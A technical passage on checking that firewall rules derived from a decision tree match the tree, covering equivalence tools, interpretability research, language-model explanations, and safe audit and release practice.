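| Halves rounded to even | port 1024, length ≤ 512, rate ≥ 6 | drop | accept | unknown |
| Halves rounded to even | port 1024, length ≥ 513, rate 6 to 20 | drop | accept | unknown |
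| Halves rounded to even | port ≥ 1025, rate 6 | drop | accept | unknown |

To rank the regions, multiply the number of flows n in each region r by the average harm h that one wrong decision does there. The total cost of a fault is

cost = Σ nᵣ hᵣ.

Errors in the same direction can do more harm in one region than in another. Suppose blocking a flow of short packets does one unit of harm, but blocking a flow of long packets does five because it often interrupts a large upload. The first region in the table then accounts for 600 units of harm and the second for 1,500, although the second has half as many flows.

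Recorded traffic is a reasonable way to weight regions where the rules block too much, but a poor way to weight regions where they accept too much, because attackers adapt. For example, if no recorded flows went to port 1024, the first two rounding regions would have a weight of zero. For regions like these, it makes more sense to check which services an attacker could reach through the gap, and to close it if any of them matter.

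The same kind of comparison works for edits. Liu describes algorithms that calculate the exact impact of a proposed change to a firewall policy. An operator could use them to see which traffic a new rule would affect before installing it.

### How large the diagrams get

The amount of computation such a comparison needs depends on the size of the diagrams. Each rule's range has two end points, so n rules divide a field into at most 2n − 1 ranges that at least one rule covers. A diagram over d fields therefore has at most (2n − 1)^d paths, or about 10³³ for 1,000 rules and ten fields.

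Wahdwa, Pal and colleagues (2015), in *Rules in Play*, lower this bound by keeping track of which rules can still match on each branch. Only one of the 2n − 1 ranges can lie inside all n rules. In the worst case, two others lie inside n − 1 rules, two more inside n − 2, and so on down to one, and branches with fewer rules split less at the next field. If f(n, d) is the largest possible number of paths, then

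f(n, d) = f(n, d − 1) + 2 × [f(1, d − 1) + … + f(n − 1, d − 1)],

with f(n, 1) = 2n − 1 and f(1, d) = 1. For the compact list, which has four rules including the default and three fields, the bound falls from 343 to 63, although 12 cells are enough. For 1,000 rules and ten fields, it falls to 2.8 × 10²⁶. This is the best possible bound, since Wahdwa and colleagues construct a policy that reaches it, but it is still far too large to be practical.

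They give three reasons why diagrams of real policies are much smaller. Many rules require a single value for a field, many others allow any value, and some fields have only a few possible values. They checked their bounds on about two million generated policies, none of which exceeded them.

Only some of this applies to rules from a tree. CART's conditions are ranges, so they rarely specify a single value, and lengths and rates can take many values. But shortened rules leave many features unrestricted. Their conditions also tend to be one-sided, such as "rate at most 20", so they divide a feature's range at one point instead of two.

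### FIREMAN and measured running times

In *FIREMAN*, Yuan, Mai and colleagues use binary decision diagrams to check a firewall against every possible packet. Each diagram tests one bit of the packet header at a time and stores identical parts only once. If the order of the bits is fixed, every set of packets has exactly one such diagram, so the program can compare two huge sets without listing their members.

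FIREMAN goes through the list once and keeps three sets: the packets accepted so far (A), those denied so far (D) and those that remain (R). An accept rule that matches the packets in P adds R ∩ P to A, and a deny rule adds R ∩ P to D. At the end, the program compares A with a blacklist of packets that the firewall must block and a whitelist of those it must accept. To check rules against a tree, an operator could use the drop leaves as the blacklist and the accept leaves as the whitelist. If A contains the whole whitelist and nothing from the blacklist, the rules match the tree exactly.

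Because the sets reflect all the earlier rules, FIREMAN also finds rules that no single rule shadows but several together do, which comparing rules in pairs can miss. It checked a generated list of 800 rules in less than three seconds, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of rules. In the largest test, with 20 firewalls and five connections each, checking all the routes through the network took just under 20 minutes.

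Yuan and colleagues also ran FIREMAN on three real configurations with 36, 94 and 249 rules, and found eight policy violations. In one case, the administrator had written that the firewall should block all unroutable addresses. The firewall blocked private addresses, but a general rule for two common services let in traffic from unassigned address blocks.

FIREMAN also raised 16 warnings about overlapping rules with different decisions, all in the same configuration. Yuan and colleagues think these were probably deliberate exceptions.

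Solvers are also fast on firewalls. Zhang, Mahmoud and colleagues (2012), in *Verification and synthesis of firewalls using SAT and QBF*, translate questions about firewalls into satisfiability problems. Elmallah and Gouda report that many of their tests for equivalence, implication and redundancy took less than five seconds each on firewalls of about 2,000 rules, produced by a generator that imitates policies people write.

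There is less evidence for rules from trees. When Siala and colleagues used a solver to check for redundant conditions, the checks exceeded the one-hour limit on about a tenth of the scikit-learn trees. Those checks need at least one solver query for every condition, while an equivalence check needs only one for every leaf, so it should usually be faster. On a large tree, though, the equivalence check may still not finish, and the operator then won't know whether the rules and tree agree.

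### What the proof assumes

A proof of equivalence applies to a mathematical model of the device. In the packet filter's model, the rate is a number in the input, so the proof doesn't cover differences in how the device counts connections. The model also has to include how the device handles missing values and which number formats it uses.

The model can also allow too many inputs or too few. If the solver reports a disagreement about an impossible packet, such as one of length 0, the remedy is to add a minimum length to the model and run the solver again. But if that minimum is too high, the solver doesn't check some packets that can arrive, and the proof may miss a real disagreement.

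Diekmann, Hupel and Carle show in *Semantics-Preserving Simplification of Real-World Firewall Rule Sets* how badly an incomplete model can fail. They ran the analysis tool ITVal on the firewall of a small storage device. The firewall limits the rate of some packets, blocks several services, accepts the local network and drops everything else. ITVal should have divided the possible source addresses into two groups, the local network and the rest, but it put them all in one because it couldn't interpret the rate limits. When they removed the first two rules, including the one that applied the limits, ITVal produced the correct result.

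The same happened on their laboratory's firewall, which had 2,800 rules. ITVal finished in about a minute, but it grouped the rest of the internet with a block of addresses that the firewall drops. A tool may finish quickly because it skipped most of the rules.

They solve this by treating a condition that a tool can't interpret as unknown rather than true or false. Their program generates two simpler rule sets from the original rules. The first accepts every packet the firewall accepts and possibly others, so the firewall drops any packet that this set drops. The second accepts only packets that the firewall accepts. If the two sets differ on a packet, the analysis can't determine the firewall's decision.

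Suppose a tool can interpret the packet filter's port and length but not its rate. In the more permissive version of the compact list, rule D loses its only condition and accepts everything. In the stricter version, B and D never match, which leaves only A. The two versions agree only on short packets to low ports, so the tool can confirm the decisions for the 6,000 flows in leaf A but not for any of the other 4,000.

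With the simplified rules for the laboratory's firewall, ITVal put the dropped addresses into a separate group. The simplified sets had only about 1,000 and 500 rules, but analyzing them took more than ten times as much time and memory as before, probably because ITVal could now interpret all the rules.

The program that builds the model can also contain errors. Diekmann and his co-authors wrote a step for removing unknown conditions that everybody involved thought was correct, and they saw no problem in early tests on firewalls. They found the mistake only when they tried and failed to prove the step correct in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The step relied on an equation that holds for true and false but not for unknown. Few operators will write a machine-checked proof, but they can at least run one input from each cell, or from each leaf if there are too many cells,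 on the actual device. This would catch many errors in the model, because the device doesn't depend on the model.

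## Whether people can check and maintain the rules

Even when a proof shows that the rules match the tree, a person still has to judge whether the decisions make sense, and someone will have to change the rules later. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz et al., 2018) observes that researchers have rarely addressed interpretability explicitly, because they often equate it with having a tree or a rule set. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-Hoc Interpretability for High-Stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) argues that a transparent model isn't necessarily comprehensible. How well a reader can understand a set of rules depends largely on whether they can judge each rule separately.

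### Hidden conditions in an ordered list

In an unordered set without conflicts, an auditor can judge each rule alone. The packet filter's leaf rule E drops every flow to a high port at a rate of 6 or more, and no other rule can change that. An auditor who finds this too strict can be sure the problem is real without reading the other four rules. Siala and colleagues prove two general results for rules whose conditions require a feature to have a particular value. If a rule matches an input and conflicts with no other rule, its conditions are a sufficient reason for the decision. If the whole set has no conflicts and the rule has no redundant conditions, its conditions are also a minimal reason, so a person can read a minimal reason directly from the rule.

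In an ordered list, rule 40 means "these conditions hold, and none of the first 39 rules matched". The last rule of the compact list is "rate at least 6, drop". With its hidden conditions, it becomes:

```
rate >= 6
and not (port <= 1023 and length <= 512)   (rule A)
and not (port <= 1023 and rate <= 20)      (rule B)
and not (rate <= 5)                        (rule D)
-> drop
```

The line for rule D adds nothing, because a rate of at least 6 already excludes it. The other two lines combine, and the rule simplifies to:

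```
rate >= 6, and either port >= 1024
           or (length >= 513 and rate >= 21)   -> drop
```

This describes leaves C and E, with 500 flows, although the short version seems to cover 1,400.

A rule read alone is accurate if every earlier rule makes the same decision. Rule B comes after rule A, but both accept, so the filter accepts every flow that B matches. In a list of accept rules with a default of drop, an auditor can therefore read each accept rule alone. Only the default depends on the other rules, because it drops only the flows that none of them match.

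Lists that mix accept and drop rules are much harder to read. Suppose 20 of the rules before rule 40 have the opposite decision and three conditions each. Each of these rules can fail to match in three ways, one per condition, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations in which all 20 fail. Many of these would be impossible or duplicates, but nobody could go through them by hand.

### Why explaining a list is hard

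Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, use a strict test of interpretability: whether a person can explain a single decision by inspecting the model. An explanation is a set S of features whose values force the decision, whatever the values of the other features. If v is the input and κ(v) the decision, this means that

for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

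The explanation must also be minimal, so that leaving out any feature would make it insufficient.

The conditions of the matching rule may not be enough to explain a decision. Suppose the compact list drops a 1,000-byte packet to port 8080 from a source with a rate of 10. The last rule makes this decision, and it tests only the rate. But rule B would have accepted the packet if it had been sent to port 80, so the explanation has to include the port.

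Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give a method that always finds a sufficient explanation. It starts with the features in the matching rule. Then, for each earlier rule with a different decision, it adds the feature in the first condition that the input fails. For the packet to port 8080, this correctly gives the rate and the port.

The recipe can include more details than the explanation needs. If a source with a rate of 3 sends a 1,000-byte packet to port 80, rule B accepts it, and the recipe gives the port and the rate. The rate alone would be enough, because rule D, further down the list, accepts everything at that rate. To find a minimal explanation, a person may therefore have to consider the rules after the matching one as well as those before it.

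Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find minimal explanations for decision lists unless P = NP. *No silver bullet* adds that it is NP-complete to decide whether any change to the input would change a list's decision. The proof turns a logical formula into a list whose decision changes only for an input that satisfies the whole formula. For trees, both problems have polynomial-time algorithms.

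Finding minimal explanations is hard for unordered rule sets as well as ordered ones, because several overlapping rules can together make a condition unnecessary. Siala and colleagues' result avoids this difficulty by assuming that no redundant conditions remain. Removing them is still hard, but a solver only has to do it once, before anyone reads the rules.

These results concern the worst case, and short lists can still be manageable. A person can check the compact list in all 12 cells within minutes. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva left out recent algorithms for sparse lists partly because these lists had only a couple of rules and a few conditions, which made them too small to be of interest for their work.

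Computers can also explain the decisions of long rule lists. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 lists on 72 datasets, with between 6 and 2,055 rules per list. Their solver found every minimal explanation for every example within the limit of half an hour per list. It also found the smallest sets of features whose change could alter each decision. These sets averaged at most 2.8 features, while the explanations averaged up to 15.8. An operator may therefore get a much shorter answer by asking what would have to change for the filter to accept a flow than by asking why the filter dropped it.

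Trees aren't clearly better than lists if a person just reads the path as the explanation. *No silver bullet* found that, on the worst dataset for lists, about 50% of the features in the recipe's explanations were unnecessary. The worst figure for paths through the optimised IAI trees was about 60%. On one path in a published tree for diagnosing heart disease, at least 10 of the 19 tests were redundant. An explanation with extra features is still correct, but it can lead an auditor to think that the port mattered when it didn't.

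### Experiments with readers

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table...*, compared how well people use decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several features. Participants classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. Decision tables did significantly better than the other formats on accuracy, speed and participants' confidence in their answers.

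These were single-hit tables, in which each case matches exactly one entry. The packet filter's five leaf rules have the same property, and an operator could easily put them in a table with columns for port, length and rate. But *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) points out that the participants were all business students with no experience of any of the formats. Administrators who read firewall rules every day might do better with rules.

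Tables may also help people who write the logic themselves. In *An empirical investigation comparing IF-THEN rules and decision tables* (Halverson, 1993), 30 undergraduates programmed expert systems over eight weeks. After four weeks, their decision tables covered the cases significantly more consistently than IF-THEN rules did.

Piltaver and colleagues used some of Huysmans's tasks in a survey, but only with trees. They asked 69 people, including novices and experts in data mining, 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. The depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question had the most influence on its difficulty, more than the size of the tree. If the same holds for rule lists, rule 40 will be hard to check even if it has only one condition, because the reader has to go through the 39 rules before it.

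In a more recent experiment, reported in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Ninety-nine participants saw explanations of decision trees, and the rest saw explanations of logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. They judged whether statements about medical predictions were true, false or impossible to infer. Half of the participants answered wrongly when they saw the structure of the model, compared with 15% when they saw a plot of how two features affect the prediction.

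Some statements were about things the explanation didn't cover. Participants who wrongly thought they could judge these statements were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't, and participants who saw trees made this mistake more often than those who saw logistic regression. Reading "rate at least 6, drop" as the filter's whole policy on fast sources would be a similar mistake.

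None of these experiments tested administrators on ordered firewall rules. The closest evidence comes from faults in real policies.

### Faults that experts leave behind

*Detecting and Resolving Firewall Policy Anomalies* (Hu, Ahn and Kulkarni, 2012) cites two discouraging findings. Al-Shaer and Hamed found anomalies in policies maintained by several administrators, nine of them experts. Wool examined policies from different organisations and found security flaws in all of them. Wool's result is more worrying because an anomaly can be a deliberate exception. Neither finding includes an error rate per rule, so they don't show how often a reviewer misses a fault.

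Hu and colleagues also built a tool, FAME, that resolves conflicts by reordering rules. It chooses whether to allow or deny the traffic in each conflict, mostly from a score for the security risk. In their tests on real policies, the existing order gave the action FAME chose for 63% of the conflicts, and FAME's order did so for 92%. The existing order wasn't necessarily wrong for the other 37%, since FAME's choices may differ from what the administrators intended.

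Conflicts are hard to fix one at a time because the same rule is often involved in several. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, moving two rules to settle a single conflict affects five other groups of packets. In their largest policy, one set of linked conflicts involved 18 rules, which can be ordered in about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ ways. Hu and colleagues consider it almost impossible to resolve conflicts by hand in large policies.

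FAME shows the conflicts in a grid, with a row for each rule and a column for each group of packets that match the same rules. For the compact list, one column would cover long packets to low ports at rates from 6 to 20, with marks for both rule B and the drop rule. The reader could see the hidden condition there without working it out.

### Explanations in plain language

A language model can also describe the rules in ordinary sentences. Ziems, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-4, then a leading model, in *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection*. They trained a tree with at most four levels of tests to detect attacks. For each of ten decisions, they gave GPT-4 the tree, the path taken through it and descriptions of the features, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation. For comparison, they used a simple template to produce an explanation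 with one sentence per test.

Ten evaluators, half with a background in machine learning and half in security, then answered questions about whether a different feature value would have changed the decision. On average, they got 17.3 out of 25 right with GPT-4's explanations and 12.4 with the template's. The sample was small and individual scores varied widely, but GPT-4's explanations seem to have helped.

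Ziems and colleagues note that the quiz measured what readers understood, not whether the explanations were correct. They also found that quality declined as trees got deeper and prompts got longer. Current models handle far longer prompts, so depth is probably less of a problem now. Fluent but inaccurate text is still a problem, and Xuan and colleagues' results suggest why. People most often over-interpreted the explanations they understood best.

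For the compact list, a language model might write that "the filter blocks sources that open connections too quickly". This is a fair paraphrase of the last rule, but it is wrong for 900 of the 10,000 flows. A model may also add an unsupported reason, such as that attackers often use high ports, when CART split there only because the split separated the training examples well. Evaluators rated the background knowledge in GPT-4's explanations as high 52% of the time, compared with 30% for the template. But the tree contains no background knowledge, so nobody can check those parts of the text against it.

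It is safest to let a template write the conditions and the decision, and to use the language model only for clearly labeled background. If the model writes everything, a second program can translate its text back into conditions, and a solver can compare them with the rule's conditions, including the hidden ones. The operator should also regenerate the text after every edit, because an old explanation can still sound convincing after the rule has changed.

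### Recording what an audit changes

Suppose an audit finds that 50 of the 400 flows in leaf E come from legitimate customers. They all go to a service on port 8443 at rates from 6 to 20, and no other recorded flows do. The operator adds an exception to the compact list, above the last rule:

```
port = 8443, rate 6 to 20   -> accept
```

This corrects 50 decisions, so accuracy rises by 0.5 percentage points. Fidelity falls from 100% to 99.5% overall, and to 90% on the flows that the tree drops. A rounding error that let in 50 attacks would lower fidelity by the same amounts.

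The operator therefore needs a record of intended differences, separate from the list of faults. Each entry should give the conditions of the region, the old and new decisions, the reason, who approved the change and when to review it. The reference for later checks is then a corrected version of the tree, T\*:

T\*(x) = the recorded decision if x is in a recorded region, and T(x) otherwise.

If the rules and T\* give different decisions for an input, the difference is accidental. Comparing them also catches mistakes in the edit. If somebody types 8433 instead of 8443, the rules differ from T\* on both ports. Two recorded regions with different decisions must not overlap, because T\* would then give two decisions for the same input.

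Deliberately shortened rules need the same treatment: somebody has to approve each disagreement region or restore the missing conditions.

The rules that are easiest to audit aren't always the easiest to edit. The exception takes one line in the compact list, but in the unordered leaf rules it conflicts with rule E, which the operator has to split into three rules, one for ports 1024 to 8442, one for ports from 8444 up, and one for port 8443 at rates of 21 or more. It may be simpler to keep the leaf rules and the exceptions as separate documents for people to read, and have a program generate the device's list from both.

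### Releasing a new version

An exact list can still fail on the device, so a careful release has several steps:

1. Check that the rules match T\* on every possible input.
2. Replay recorded traffic through the device's own software. With the exception for port 8443, exactly 50 of the 10,000 decisions should differ from the tree's, and any other number needs an explanation.
3. Run the new rules in log-only mode, in which the device records their decisions while the old rules stay in force.
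4. Enforce the new rules on a small part of the network, and watch how many flows each rule decides.
5. Extend them to the whole network, and keep the previous version ready for a rollback.

Running the rules in log-only mode tests them on current traffic without blocking anyone, but it can't show every effect of enforcement. If the device counts only the connections it accepts, the rates it measures may change once it enforces the new rules. This is one reason to start enforcement on a small part of the network.

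Counters for each rule can reveal faults that don't show up in a total. The table shows the expected counts for the compact list before the exception and the counts if somebody deletes the port test from rule B.

| Rule | Expected flows | Flows without the port test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| B | 2,000 | 3,750 |
| D | 1,500 | 0 |
| Drop | 500 | 250 |

The fault changes only 2.5% of the decisions, but rule B's count almost doubles and rule D stops matching anything.

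In an ordered list, counts can also change when nothing is wrong. If rule B moves above rule A, B's count rises from 2,000 to at least 7,400, though every decision stays the same. A rule with a count of zero isn't necessarily useless, because it may be there to catch a rare attack.

To prepare for a rollback, the operator should save the rules together with the tree, the recorded exceptions and the settings that determine how the device computes each feature. Restoring the rules alone won't help if the fault is in how the device counts connections. The operator should also decide in advance what triggers a rollback, such as drops reaching twice the expected number. Many firewalls let established connections continue after a rule change, so the operator may have to close connections that the faulty rules let in.

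### Editing or retraining

Editing the rules suits a specific mistake that a few conditions can describe, such as the one on port 8443. It takes effect quickly and leaves most of the audited rules unchanged. But as exceptions accumulate, the tree becomes a poor guide to what the filter does.

Retraining is better when the traffic has changed broadly or when exceptions keep appearing in the same leaf, but it may produce an entirely new set of rules that nobody has audited. To limit the work, an auditor can compare the leaves of the old and new trees and start with the regions where the decision has changed. The auditor only has to read the rest if the old audit missed something.

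Retraining doesn't guarantee that the tree learns the corrections. Fifty corrected labels among the 400 flows in leaf E may not be enough for CART to make a separate leaf, so the operator should test each exception against the new tree before deleting it. The new training data may also contain too few corrections for harmless flows that the filter dropped, because those flows never reach the server and nobody finds out they were harmless unless an analyst investigates.

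Editing the rules but not the tree leaves two versions to maintain. IDSForge avoids this because its rules are the model, so there is only one version to update.

### Learning short rules directly

An operator who only wants rules could also use an algorithm that learns them directly, without a tree. This avoids translation errors and leaves only one model to audit. But the operator has to keep the original learned rules as a reference, because an equivalence check needs them to find mistakes made in copying the rules to the device.

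Learning rules directly doesn't always produce short lists. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used the rule learner CN2 in their experiments, and its longest list had 2,055 rules. They left out sparse-list algorithms, which produce much shorter lists but accept only yes-or-no features. To use one for the packet filter, somebody would have to choose tests such as "rate at most 5" in advance, whereas CART finds its own thresholds.

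Unordered rules would be easier to audit, but they are difficult to learn directly. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev knew of no rigorous method that guarantees both that the rules never conflict and that they cover every possible input. Translating a tree into one rule per leaf guarantees both, so for a filter with a handful of leaves, it is probably better to limit the size of the tree and translate it exactly.

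Learning rules directly is more attractive when a tree would have to repeat the same tests in many branches, as in Pagallo's example. Both short rules in that example are drop rules, so an auditor can still read each one alone.
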